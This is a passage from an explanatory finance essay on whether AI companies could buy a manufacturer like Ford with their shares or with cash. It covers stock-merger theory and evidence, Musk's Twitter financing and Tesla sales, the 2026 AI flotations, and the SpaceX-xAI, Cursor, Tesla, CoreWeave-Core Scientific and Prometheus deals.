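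The buyer's shares still fall when investors realize they were overpriced. In the example, the value of its shareholders' stake falls from 200 on paper to 133.3, a loss of a third. Without the merger, they would have lost half. A collapse in the buyer's share price after a merger therefore doesn't prove that the merger was a mistake for the buyer.

A company with overpriced shares could also sell them for cash and build its own factories. Shleifer and Vishny treat this as the same transaction, in principle, as using the shares to buy another company. They expect new capital usually to be cheaper than a whole company, unless equipment shortages make it quicker or cheaper to buy what exists. The choice then depends on which plan investors prefer. Selling shares merely to hold the cash can make investors suspect that the shares are overpriced.

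The theory also gives companies a reason to inflate their share price. AOL Time Warner later cut its reported advertising revenue by $190 million for the eight quarters from July 2000 to June 2002. Two of those quarters fell between the merger's announcement and its completion, but the merger's terms were already fixed by then, and the sum was tiny for a company of its size.

### Why sellers accept

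If the buyer's shareholders gain only at the expense of the target's, the target ought to refuse. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that its managers may agree anyway because they plan to sell their new shares before the price falls, perhaps because they are about to retire. The buyer can also reward them personally with severance pay or good jobs. Shleifer and Vishny cite the jobs AOL gave Time Warner's managers as an example.

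Rhodes-Kropf and Viswanathan explain how honest, rational managers could accept overpriced shares too. In their model, a company's true worth is its market value multiplied by (1 − *ε*)(1 − *ρ*), where *ε* is a pricing error specific to that company and *ρ* is an error that affects the whole market. A target's managers know their company's true worth, so they can work out the total error in its share price, but they can't tell how much of that error is *ρ*, which also inflates the buyer's shares.

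Suppose that in a boom every share is priced at 100 but worth 80. The target's managers know that their company is worth 80. They guess that half of this overpricing is specific to their company, so they estimate that the buyer's shares are worth about 90. If the buyer offers shares priced at 100, the offer looks 10 better than staying independent, and the managers attribute the difference to real benefits of merging. But if the buyer's shares are more overpriced than the rest of the market and are worth only 75, the target's shareholders lose 5.

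The managers' guesses are right on average over many years, but during a boom managers at many companies err in the same direction, underestimating how much of the buyer's overpricing their own companies share. This would explain why mergers paid for in shares cluster when markets are high. Rhodes-Kropf, Robinson and Viswanathan later tested both theories by splitting each company's valuation into company-specific error, industry-wide error and long-run value, and found strong support for the idea that mispricing drives mergers.

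### Completed and failed bids

Nobody can observe how AOL would have done without Time Warner, but *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?* (Savor and Lu, 2009) studies the closest substitute, companies that attempted similar purchases and failed. It covers bids by listed American companies between 1978 and 2003 that offered either only shares or only cash. Savor and Lu checked why each failed bid had collapsed and kept the friendly ones that failed for reasons unrelated to the buyer's valuation, such as an antitrust objection, a rival offer or bad news about the target. That left 72 share bids and 76 cash bids.

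Savor and Lu counted the toymaker Mattel's failed 1996 bid for Hasbro as a refusal by Hasbro. Antitrust objections seemed to have stopped the bid, but Savor and Lu found that Hasbro had sought them out as a defence.

They then compared each bidder's shares with those of up to ten companies of similar size, valuation and industry. Bidders that completed a purchase with shares did 13.1% worse than the comparison companies over three years, and those whose share bids failed did 44.2% worse. The gap was 13.6 percentage points after one year, 22.2 after two and 31.2 after three. It was wider for the most highly valued bidders and did not depend on the bubble years of 1999 and 2000. There was no statistically reliable gap between cash bidders that completed their purchases and those that did not.

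Part of the 31 points could come from the benefits of combining two businesses, which the unlucky buyers missed. To exclude those benefits, Savor and Lu also calculated how those buyers would have done if they had owned a company similar to their target. They would have done up to 11.8 percentage points better over three years. This is the more cautious estimate of the gain from paying with overpriced shares, though it is based on only 72 bids.

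A bid can lower the buyer's share price. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, added up the changes in buyers' market values over the three days around each announcement. From 1998 to 2001, buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, compared with 1.6 cents in the 1980s. An earlier version of the paper traces this to 87 of the 4,136 purchases in those four years. Shareholders lost $397 billion on those 87 and gained $157 billion on the rest.

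Most of the 87 buyers had very high valuations, and on average they lost $2.31 of market value for every dollar they spent. Even a worthless purchase should lose a buyer no more than the price it paid, so investors must also have decided that the buyers themselves were worth less than they had thought. Shleifer and Vishny left this effect out of their model for simplicity. Savor and Lu put AOL's fall in market value at 17.5% in three days.

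These losses are compatible with Savor and Lu's results, because the buyers' overpriced shares were going to fall anyway and the announcement made some of the fall happen sooner. But some of the purchases may simply have been bad, since a high share price also leaves managers freer to waste money. Moeller and colleagues' figures cannot separate the two causes.

### Newer evidence against the theory

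Eckbo, Makaew and Thorburn (2025), in *Are Bidder-Initiated Takeovers Opportunistic?*, doubt that buyers often succeed in paying with overpriced shares. They studied 2,968 purchases of listed American companies between 2000 and 2020 and read the legal filings to find out who made the first approach, which was the buyer in 57% of cases. A buyer can time a purchase to take advantage of overpriced shares only if it makes the first approach, so if buyers do this often, the purchases they started should show more signs of overpricing.

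Eckbo and colleagues found no such pattern. Using a model other researchers published in 2018, they estimated that a buyer with overpriced shares beat a rival that would have made better use of the target 6.3% of the time when the buyer made the first approach, and 7.4% when the target did. Shares in the buyer's closest competitors rose by about 0.7% on news of the bid, whereas they should have fallen if the bid had revealed that the industry was overpriced.

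Eckbo and colleagues also found that buyers were more likely to pay in shares when the target could judge the value of those shares well, because it was in a similar business, was nearby or could read the documents from a recent share sale. A buyer trying to pass off overpriced shares would instead offer them to targets less able to judge their value. Eckbo and colleagues think buyers mostly use shares to protect themselves against hidden faults in the target, since sellers who take shares bear part of the cost.

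This is good evidence about ordinary mergers, but averages over thousands of deals can hide a few extreme ones, and the large losses around 2000 came from only 87 deals. The 6–7% estimate also counts only cases in which the wrong buyer won, so it excludes any deals in which an overpriced buyer was the best owner for the target company but paid the target's shareholders too little.

### What a wary seller could ask for

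Eckbo and colleagues' evidence suggests that an AI developer is less likely to pay in shares for a carmaker, which is in a different business and usually far away. The documents Anthropic published for its stock-market listing should help sellers judge what Anthropic's shares are worth. Sellers can also refuse, as the shareholders of Core Scientific, an American data-centre company, did in 2025 when CoreWeave offered them only its own shares.

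But distrust need not stop a very large buyer. If Ford's shareholders thought OpenAI was worth only half of its $1.25 trillion valuation, they would need a 100% premium to break even, or about $97 billion of OpenAI's shares at that valuation. Those shares would be only 7.2% of the combined company.

The greater danger to a company that pays double for a carmaker in its own shares is that other investors may wonder whether it thinks those shares are worth only half their price. If Anthropic made such an offer and its shares fell by 4%, its shareholders would lose about $63 billion on paper, as much as Ford would cost with an ordinary premium.

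AOL's managers lost control after giving 45% of the votes to Time Warner's shareholders. An AI company that used its stock to buy one company the size of Ford would give up a much smaller proportion of its votes, but if it tried to buy a large part of the country's industry this way, it would give up about as large a proportion as AOL did.

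## Musk and Twitter: turning shares into cash

A seller who distrusts the buyer's shares can insist on cash, which the buyer then has to raise. Elon Musk had to do this in 2022, when he agreed to buy Twitter (now X) for $44 billion in cash. He was the richest person in the world, but most of his wealth was in shares of his companies Tesla and SpaceX. Twitter cost a little less than Ford's present market value, so the purchase is a useful guide to how much cash someone can raise from a very large shareholding.

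### The financing

Musk's first plan totaled $46.5 billion, which left room for fees and closing costs, according to Inquirer's *Musk says he has secured $46.5 billion in funding for Twitter bid*. He promised $21 billion of equity, meaning money that buys ownership and doesn't have to be repaid. He would borrow $12.5 billion through a margin loan, in which the borrower pledges shares as security. Banks including Morgan Stanley would lend the remaining $13 billion to Twitter itself, so Twitter, not Musk, would owe the interest.

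Fortune (2022) reported in early May that Musk had halved the margin loan. Three weeks later, it reported that he had eliminated the loan in a new filing (Fortune, 2022).

| Plan | Equity | Margin loan | Bank debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | $21bn | $12.5bn | $13bn |
| 4 May 2022 | $27.25bn | $6.25bn | $13bn |
| 24 May 2022 | $33.5bn | none | $13bn |

Musk did not have to supply all of the $33.5 billion himself. Outside investors had promised up to $7 billion, including $1 billion from Oracle's Larry Ellison, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk eliminates margin loan from Twitter deal funding, Tesla stock responds*. Musk already owned about 9% of Twitter, worth about $4 billion at the deal price. The Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal agreed to keep his Twitter shares instead of taking cash for them. That left Musk to find at most about $22 billion.

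Musk got most of the cash for Twitter by selling Tesla shares. He sold about $8.5 billion worth in late April 2022 and then said he planned no more sales. He went on to sell $6.9 billion in August, $4 billion in early November and $3.6 billion in December, bringing the year's total to $23 billion. The purchase closed on 27 October, so about a third of the selling came after he owned Twitter.

### Borrowing against shares

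A margin loan lets a shareholder raise cash while keeping the shares, the votes and any future rise in the price, usually without paying tax on a sale. If the borrower does not pay, the lender can sell the pledged shares. Because share prices can fall quickly, lenders advance much less than the shares are worth. Musk's $6.25 billion loan required $31.25 billion of Tesla shares as security, according to Wccftech's *Tesla Shares Win a Much-needed Respite*, so he could borrow 20 cents for each dollar of stock he pledged.

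The banks also wanted a personal guarantee. Mathews (2022) reported that Musk had given one for the original loan, so if selling Tesla shares failed to cover it, the lenders could pursue his stakes in Twitter and SpaceX and anything else he owned.

If the share price falls far enough, the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more security or early repayment. Suppose Musk had borrowed the $6.25 billion against 31.25 million Tesla shares at $1,000 each, roughly their price in April 2022, and that the lender could make a margin call once the loan exceeded 35% of the value of the shares. The loan would reach that limit if the share price fell to $571. To bring it back down to 25%, Musk could pledge another 12.5 million shares or repay $1.8 billion from other savings. If he had to raise the money by selling pledged shares, he would need to sell $2.4 billion of them, because each sale also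 reduces the security for the loan. Those sales could push the price down again and lead to another margin call.

Tesla's shares ended 2022 about 63% below their late-April price. Under the terms in this example, Musk's original $12.5 billion loan would by then have required about 135 million shares as security, ignoring Tesla's three-for-one share split in August. That is most of the 172.6 million shares he owned in April, even though the loan had looked small relative to his fortune.

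If a lender advances 20 cents per dollar of pledged shares, borrowing Ford's $63.2 billion price would take about $316 billion of shares. The largest shareholders of OpenAI or Anthropic might have that much between them, but the companies do not. A company could pledge new shares of its own, but they would be worth least when it couldn't repay the loan, which is when the lender would need them.

### What the sales did to Tesla's price

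Tesla's shares lost 65% of their value in 2022, but Musk's sales explain only a small part of this. The $23 billion of shares he sold was about 2% of Tesla's market value at the start of the year. Rising interest rates hurt shares generally. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 19%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, fell by 33%. Tesla also had its own problems, including a long shutdown of its Shanghai factory in spring and worries about Chinese demand in winter.

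A quoted price is simply the price of the latest trade, often for a few hundred shares. The people willing to pay that price want only so many, and a seller with more to sell has to attract buyers who think the shares are worth less. The resulting fall is called price impact. Traders often estimate it with a square-root rule:

price impact ≈ *σ*√(*Q*/*V*)

Here *σ* is how much the price typically moves in a day, *Q* is the value of the shares to be sold and *V* is the value of the shares normally traded in a day. In spring 2022, Tesla's share price typically moved about 4% a day and investors traded about $30 billion of its shares a day, so selling $8.5 billion should have lowered the price by about 2%.

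Tesla fell by 12% on 26 April, the day after Twitter accepted the bid, while the Nasdaq fell by 4%. Musk began selling that day but did not disclose it until two days later, so investors were probably reacting to the possibility that he would sell many more shares, by choice or because of a margin call, or that he would neglect Tesla. When he dropped the margin loan in May, Tesla's shares rose by more than 6%, according to Teslarati, on a day when the broader market rose by about 2%. This suggests that the fear of forced selling had lowered Tesla's share price more than the actual selling did.

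### How far prices fall when someone sells a lot

The square-root rule applies to trades that take hours or days. It is little help in predicting what happens if investors must permanently hold more of an asset. In the textbook view, the price barely changes, because a sale does not change a company's future profits. If the price falls, other investors see a bargain and buy.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen challenged this in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021). They estimate that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the stock market's total value by about $5, and that moving $1 out lowers it by as much. They argue that this happens because most money belongs to funds with rules about what they hold.

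Suppose one fund owns the whole stock market, worth $80, and $20 of bonds, and has to keep 80% of its money in shares. A customer withdraws $1. The fund would like to sell 80 cents of shares and 20 cents of bonds, but nobody else is there to buy shares, so it pays the customer entirely from its bonds. It now has $19 of bonds, which must be 20% of the total, so its shares must be worth $76. The fund's attempt to sell 80 cents of shares has reduced the stock market's value by $4.

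Real markets contain bargain hunters as well as rule-bound funds, and economists disagree about how much money the bargain hunters have and how fast they act. Gabaix and Koijen think there are too few of them to matter much, since hedge funds own only a small part of the market. They estimate how much trades move prices by looking at unusual trades by large groups of investors, after removing what common economic news can explain. Some of those trades may still reflect news, in which case the price moved because of the news rather than the trade. The effect may also fade as slower investors notice the bargain.

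The multiplier should be smaller for one company than for the whole market, because a fund can replace Tesla with another share much more easily than it can replace shares with bonds. Estimates are often near one, which means that selling 1% of a company lowers its price by about 1%. Larger effects occur, though. Tesla rose by 70% in the five weeks between the announcement that it would join the S&P 500 in 2020 and the day it joined, while the index rose by 2.5% (Gee, 2026, *Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?*). Funds that copy the index had to buy Tesla whatever the price, but speculators also bought early to sell to those funds, so the funds' own buying cannot account for all of the rise.

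Musk's whole Tesla stake, about 17% of the company in April 2022, would have fetched very different amounts under these estimates. With a multiplier of one, the price would have fallen steadily by 17% as he sold, and he would have received about 91% of the quoted value. If investors' reaction to the founder leaving had made the fall five times as large, he would have received about 57%, and Tesla would have ended up worth 85% less. No one has tested either calculation on a sale that large. They suggest that the quoted value of a stake is a fair guide to what a few per cent of it will fetch, but becomes a poor one if the holder sells it all.

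### The cash AI companies have raised

Raising cash is easier for a company than it was for Musk. A company sells new shares instead of a founder's old ones, usually when demand is strong, and investors expect it to spend the money on growth. Even so, the amounts companies raise are small compared with their valuations.

| Company and date | Cash raised | Valuation | Cash as part of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
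| OpenAI, spring 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | 14% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | 7% |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $85.7bn | $1.78tn | 5% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $15bn so far | $1.25tn | 1% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $117.6bn | $1.5tn | 8% |

The SpaceX amount comes from *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (SpaceX, 2026). The last valuation, at the offer price of $83 a share, comes from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

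Some of the cash in the table is less available than it looks. Amazon promised $50 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, but Jones calls that part "very much conditional". Gee notes that chipmakers and cloud companies often invest in AI developers that have agreed to spend heavily on their products. Any money OpenAI must pay its investors for computing is unavailable for buying Ford.

OpenAI's November round shows that a high valuation does not guarantee a lot of cash. The company had wanted up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a little above Ehsan's figure, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). By 12 November it had raised $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the price of Ford.

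Anthropic has more room to sell shares without losing control than AOL had. According to Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, a single Class F share carries 50.1% of all votes and belongs to a company owned by the founders. The seven technology companies that invested alongside the flotation received shares with no votes. Anthropic could therefore issue shares for years and leave the founders with a majority of the votes, provided investors kept accepting those terms.

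### Lock-ups and the few shares that trade

In a flotation, or initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public and lists them on an exchange. Most existing shareholders agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up, so at first the price depends on trading in a small part of the company, called the float. Anthropic sold about 8.4% of its shares to the public, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). SpaceX sold just under 5%.

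Because so few shares are on the market, a modest amount of buying can greatly change the value of the whole company. According to Lee, Anthropic closed at $82.79 on 25 November and at $111.78 on 2 December, with the same float, computing contracts and voting structure on both dates. The rise coincided with the shares' entry into large-company indexes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Based on MarketWatch's count of 13.4 billion shares, the increase added about $390 billion to shareholders' paper wealth in a week.

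Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Employees and some others could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Holders can sell another 303 million from 15 December and about a billion more in three stages over the following weeks. MarketWatch dates the last stage to 2 February, though Lee found another account that gives 26 February. Together these shares would more than double the float. At the 2 December price they are worth about $180 billion, nearly twice what the public paid in the flotation. Holders can sell another 1.7 billion shares after the annual results.

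Prices may fall before a release of shares rather than after it, because the dates are known in advance and many holders will keep their shares. SpaceX is the nearest precedent. It sold shares at $135 in June, and the price rose above $225 and then fell back below where it had started, all before a release on 6 August that could more than quadruple the number of shares available to trade (Brown, 2026, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*). By late November the price was only 6% below the offer price, so the extra supply had not caused a collapse, though the largest release is still to come.

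### Room for several trillion-dollar flotations

In April 2026, Gee worried that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would ask investors for too much at once. He expected the three to raise more than $180 billion, although American IPOs had raised more than $100 billion in total in only one of the previous 46 years. Pension funds, endowments and sovereign wealth funds were already near their limits for AI. Index funds would have to buy some shares, and a Nasdaq rule change would help by letting very large companies join its main index after 15 trading days. But he estimated that these funds and managers who follow the index would buy only $35–65 billion of shares across all three companies, and they would have to sell other shares to pay for them.

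Gee also sets out the opposing argument, that past flotations are a poor guide if AI takes over a large part of office work. Rising profits would then attract new buyers, and index funds would add to the demand. The companies could sell more shares at higher prices and buy other businesses with them.

So far, markets have absorbed more than Gee feared. The SpaceX and Anthropic flotations and the private sale to Anthropic's suppliers together raised $205 billion, excluding OpenAI. Anthropic priced its shares above the $70–78 range it first proposed. If investors paid by selling other shares, Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier would imply a fall of about $1 trillion in the rest of the market. That is only a percent or two of the value of all American shares and would be hard to notice among ordinary price movements.

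Investor demand for AI companies' shares still has limits. Reuters reported that by early November investors valued Anthropic's planned flotation at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of $2 trillion. According to estimates Gee collected, OpenAI may need another $115–218 billion by 2029, so it will have to return to the same investors repeatedly.

Investors have also bought only the small part of these companies that was for sale. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX Update*, expects index-related buying to absorb less than 9% of the SpaceX shares that become available in the first year. Musk owns about half of the company, and his 6.4 billion shares leave their lock-up all at once around 13 June 2027. At the late November price they are worth about $816 billion, nearly nine times what the public paid for Anthropic's shares. He could probably sell enough of them to buy Ford, as he sold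 enough Tesla shares to buy Twitter, but he could not sell them all at close to that price. SpaceX has begun to avoid this problem by buying companies with shares.

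## SpaceX, CoreWeave and Bezos: AI firms bidding for other companies

In 2026 SpaceX issued new shares to buy two AI businesses and spent the autumn negotiating to merge with Tesla, which owns car factories. In 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had offered its own shares for a chain of data centres. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, reportedly sought $100 billion in cash to buy manufacturers. So far an AI business has bought software with shares worth roughly as much as Ford, without much trouble. But both attempts to win over the public shareholders of companies with large physical assets failed, mainly over price.

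### xAI: a rocket maker buys an AI developer

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gave xAI's owners 20% of the combined company. They received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and some executives could take $75.46 a share in cash instead, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. Those terms imply a SpaceX share price of about $527, or $105 after the five-for-one split in May.

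Neither company had a market price at the time, and Musk controlled both. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its flotation, calls the two companies "entities under common control" and dates the merger to the day of the announcement. No public shareholders had to approve it. If $250 billion was too much for xAI, the other investors in SpaceX bore most of the cost. (xAI had itself bought X in March 2025, so the company for which Musk had raised so much cash in 2022 now belongs to SpaceX.)

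SpaceX did get physical assets this way. xAI had built data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use part of their capacity, about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

But the company with the rocket and satellite factories bought the AI developer, whereas Alexander imagines the reverse. The result is similar in one respect, since a single management now directs both the AI models and the rocket plants. An AI developer can therefore come under the same management as a manufacturer without being worth more than it.

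### Cursor: the price of Ford, paid for software

Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, makes a program in which AI agents write and edit code. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing and got an option to buy it for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. If SpaceX decided not to buy, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services, a total of $10 billion.

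The option fixed the payment at $60 billion in new SpaceX shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before completion. A higher share price therefore meant fewer new shares and less dilution.

| SpaceX share price | Shares needed for $60bn | Part of the enlarged SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| $135 (flotation price) | 444.4 million | 3.3% |
| $202.50 (50% higher) | 296.3 million | 2.2% |
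| $225 (near the summer peak) | 266.7 million | 2.0% |

SpaceX confirmed the purchase in mid-June, days after going public, when its shares had already risen by nearly 50%. Stan (2026), in *SpaceX's soaring stock makes acquisitions cheaper*, described the rise as an advantage in buying companies, one that Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted. At the higher share price, SpaceX would have needed 148 million fewer shares than at the IPO price, a saving of $20 billion at $135 each.

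SpaceX never got that saving, because the deal used the share price just before completion, and the shares had fallen back by then. The deal closed on 14 August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the figures from the closing filing: 391 million shares for Cursor's stock and vested staff awards, plus replacement awards covering another 29.1 million unvested shares and 44.4 million options. The $60 billion covers all of these, so the average price must have been between $129 and $143, depending on how much the options were worth, which is about where the shares had started in June.

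The purchase still diluted SpaceX's shareholders very little. The 391 million shares equalled about 3% of those outstanding, almost exactly the stake Ford's shareholders would get in the earlier calculation. The deal closed two months after the merger agreement. On this evidence, Alexander is right that a company with a trillion-dollar valuation can buy a company of Ford's size with shares, and fairly quickly.

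Cursor, which SpaceX bought with those shares, is a very different company from Ford. At the end of January it had $3.1 billion of assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, so its other assets had a book value of about $400 million. Nordqvist puts the price at 23 times Cursor's annualised revenue. SpaceX wanted Cursor's product, its business customers and the data that programmers generate as they work, which SpaceX hopes will improve Grok.

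Cursor had good reasons to accept. It had told customers that a shortage of computing power was holding back its models, and SpaceX had plenty. Cursor's owners would get shares they could eventually sell on an exchange, and the floating share count protected them against any fall in the price before completion. After that, they would carry the same risk as every other SpaceX shareholder.

### Tesla: one chief executive, two sets of shareholders

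The merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla are the closest example of an AI company acquiring car factories. Musk, who runs both companies, confirmed in October 2026 that their boards were exploring a merger. On 7 December both companies announced that they had ended the talks without agreeing on price and other terms (Berkowitz, 2026, *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*). Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower.

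The Tesla merger would have been far larger relative to the buyer than a purchase of Ford. At the last close before the announcement, SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion. An all-stock deal at those values would have given Tesla's shareholders 47.5% of the combined company. Advisers and investors expected them to want a premium of about 20%, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026). With that premium, they would have owned 52%.

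News of the talks also made the merger more expensive. *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Tesla's shares rose by nearly 14% and SpaceX's fell by about 6% after Musk confirmed the talks. Some of the movement may have had other causes, but it made one Tesla share worth 21% more SpaceX shares than before. With a 20% premium on top, SpaceX would have had to pay about 45% more of its shares than Tesla's market price required before the news. By contrast, Vodafone's own shares rose during its 1999 bid, which accounted for much of the increase in its offer.

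Musk's control of SpaceX made parts of the deal easier. He has over 80% of the votes because he holds nearly all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. SpaceX could therefore have more than doubled its share count without Musk losing control. If it had bought Tesla at the 20% premium with one-vote shares, he would have kept roughly 70% of the votes in the combined company. AOL's managers had no such protection when they gave 45% of their company to Time Warner's shareholders.

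At Tesla, however, Musk has only about a fifth of the votes, and the merger needed a majority of all Tesla shares, including those whose owners didn't vote. Even if his own shares counted, he had to win over about three-eighths of the rest. Musk called this "quite a high hurdle".

Musk had a personal interest in the price because he was on both sides of the deal, so each board gave the negotiations to a special committee that excluded him. Compared with no premium, a 20% premium would have shifted about $155 billion of the combined company's value from SpaceX's shareholders to Tesla's. Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX and, if his stake matches his votes, about 20% of Tesla, so the premium would have cost him about $39 billion net. He might have thought that a fair price for a majority of the votes over Tesla's factories, but SpaceX's committee had to consider the other shareholders, who would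 help pay for the premium without gaining control.

xAI presented none of these difficulties. Musk controlled both companies, both were private, and the merger took effect on the day he announced it. A common chief executive can remove a hostile management from the list of obstacles, but he cannot make the public shareholders of one company accept the other's shares.

The talks may restart. Primack (2026), in *Don't count out the SpaceX-Tesla merger*, points out that Musk controls the vote at SpaceX, so he could raise its offer almost on his own authority. Primack adds that the fall in Tesla's shares may make its board more willing to agree. Berkowitz notes that the announcement could be a bargaining move. A higher SpaceX share price would also help, since the shares were still trading below their flotation price.

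Primack also argues that SpaceX wants Tesla for its chips and has little interest in the cars. Other attractions are Tesla's humanoid robots, which could use Grok, and its batteries and solar panels, which could go into the data centres SpaceX hopes to put in orbit. If he is right, the car plants would be incidental to the purchase. That would still fit Alexander's scenario, because he expects an AI to want robots and to use car factories to make them.

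SpaceX already gets some of this without owning Tesla. *SpaceX-Tesla merger talk turns serious after the IPO* (Popa, 2026) reports that the two companies are building a chip plant, Terafab, with Intel as a supplier, and that Tesla is putting SpaceX's satellite-internet hardware in its planned robotaxi. Tesla owns a stake in SpaceX, and SpaceX spent $131 million on Tesla's Cybertruck pickups in 2025. Musk's authority at both companies presumably makes such deals easier. But unless SpaceX owned all of Tesla, a SpaceX order that harmed Tesla's other shareholders would invite a lawsuit, because Tesla's directors owe duties to those shareholders.

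### CoreWeave and the fixed exchange ratio

CoreWeave, which rents computing to businesses and AI laboratories, made a much smaller offer for a company whose data centres it plainly needed. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin-mining company based in Texas, has more than a gigawatt of operating capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Core Scientific shareholders dismiss $9B CoreWeave deal over valuation worries* (2025). CoreWeave already leased from Core Scientific as a large customer, and it hoped the purchase would save it about $10 billion in future leasing costs, CoinDesk (2025) reported.

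In July 2025 the boards of CoreWeave and Core Scientific agreed on an all-stock deal worth about $9 billion. Core Scientific's shareholders would get 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each of their own. *CoreWeave $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific*, a notice from CoreWeave's lawyers, Davis Polk, describes this as a fixed exchange ratio, so the sellers would bear any fall in CoreWeave's share price before completion. The same was true of the AOL deal, but not of the Cursor deal.

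CoreWeave's share price fell after the companies announced the deal. Coinspeaker's *Core Scientific Shareholders Vote Against $9B CoreWeave Merger* puts the offer's value at the announcement at $20.40 a share, which implies a CoreWeave price of about $165. Bloomberg's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025) gives both companies' share prices during trading on 30 October, soon after the vote. The later figures below are calculated from those prices and their percentage changes.

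| | CoreWeave share | Value of 0.1235 shares | Core Scientific share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2025 | about $165 | $20.40 | not given |
| Before the vote, October 2025 | about $140 | $17.29 | $20.77 |
| After the vote, 30 October 2025 | $130.47 | $16.11 | $22.02 |

By the time of the vote, a Core Scientific shareholder could get about $3.50 more per share by selling on the stock exchange than the merger would pay. The market price was above the offer partly because investors already expected the merger to fail. If completion had looked certain, the shares would have traded close to $17.29, the value holders would receive. The shares rose to $22.02 after the vote, which suggests that investors thought the company was worth more on its own, at least that day.

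The main objections were that the price was too low and that the terms gave no protection against swings in CoreWeave's share price. Sellers often get that protection from a collar, a clause that adjusts the number of shares they receive if the buyer's share price leaves an agreed range. Just before the vote, an offer worth $20.40 a share would have required 0.1457 CoreWeave shares, 18% more than CoreWeave had promised.

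Two Seas Capital, a large Core Scientific shareholder, campaigned against the merger for months, and ISS, which advises investment funds on how to vote, also opposed it, according to Blockspace's *CoreWeave’s acquisition of Core Scientific fails as CORZ shareholders balk at price* (2025). Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that specialises in AI, bought Core Scientific shares, apparently betting that the deal would collapse. An investor can be very optimistic about AI and still prefer owning the data centres to owning shares in the company that rents them.

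I think distrust of CoreWeave's shares was only part of the reason Core Scientific's shareholders refused the offer. They also knew that the demand for AI that had made CoreWeave valuable had done the same for data centres with a power supply. An AI boom lets AI companies pay more, but it also raises the price of whatever they are short of. Ford's plants have not risen in value in the same way, so an AI developer might find them cheaper, relative to its own shares, than a data centre.

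Fixed ratios can also favour the seller. In 2025 EchoStar, an American telecoms company, agreed to sell SpaceX some radio spectrum for cash and 261.8 million shares, a post-split figure given in the prospectus. Those shares were worth $27.6 billion at the price used in the xAI merger and $35.3 billion at the flotation price four months later. Because the number of shares was fixed, EchoStar benefited from the rise, just as Core Scientific's holders would have lost from a fall.

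CoreWeave could have afforded to offer more for Core Scientific. *Core Scientific Shareholders Vote Against Acquisition by CoreWeave* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Core Scientific's shareholders would have owned less than 10% of the combined company. To match the $22.02 at which their shares traded after the vote, CoreWeave would have had to issue 37% more shares than it offered, raising their stake to about 13% at most.

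### Bezos: cash for factories

Bezos and the scientist Vik Bajaj founded and jointly run Prometheus, an AI company. In March 2026, journalists reported that Bezos was also planning a $100 billion fund, linked to Prometheus, to buy manufacturers. Of the plans here, this comes closest to people who build AI deliberately buying industry.

The fund would not depend on a high share valuation, since its investors would put in cash. Prometheus, valued at $41 billion, could hardly buy a company the size of Ford with its own shares. If it paid $63.2 billion in shares for Ford, Ford's holders would own 61% of the combined company. A $100 billion fund could buy Ford and have over a third of its money left, before any borrowing.

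As far as public reports show, the fund has not raised its money or bought a manufacturer. Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026 from Bezos, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and others, according to *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). That money belongs to the AI company, not the fund, and Bezos said much of it would go on computing (Сизов, 2026, *«Прометей» Джеффа Безоса залучає 12 мільярдів доларів на створення «штучного інженера-генерала»*). An earlier round brought in $6.2 billion. The two rounds add up to $18.2 billion, which conflicts with the total of about $14.5 billion in a Chinese account of the company, *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026).

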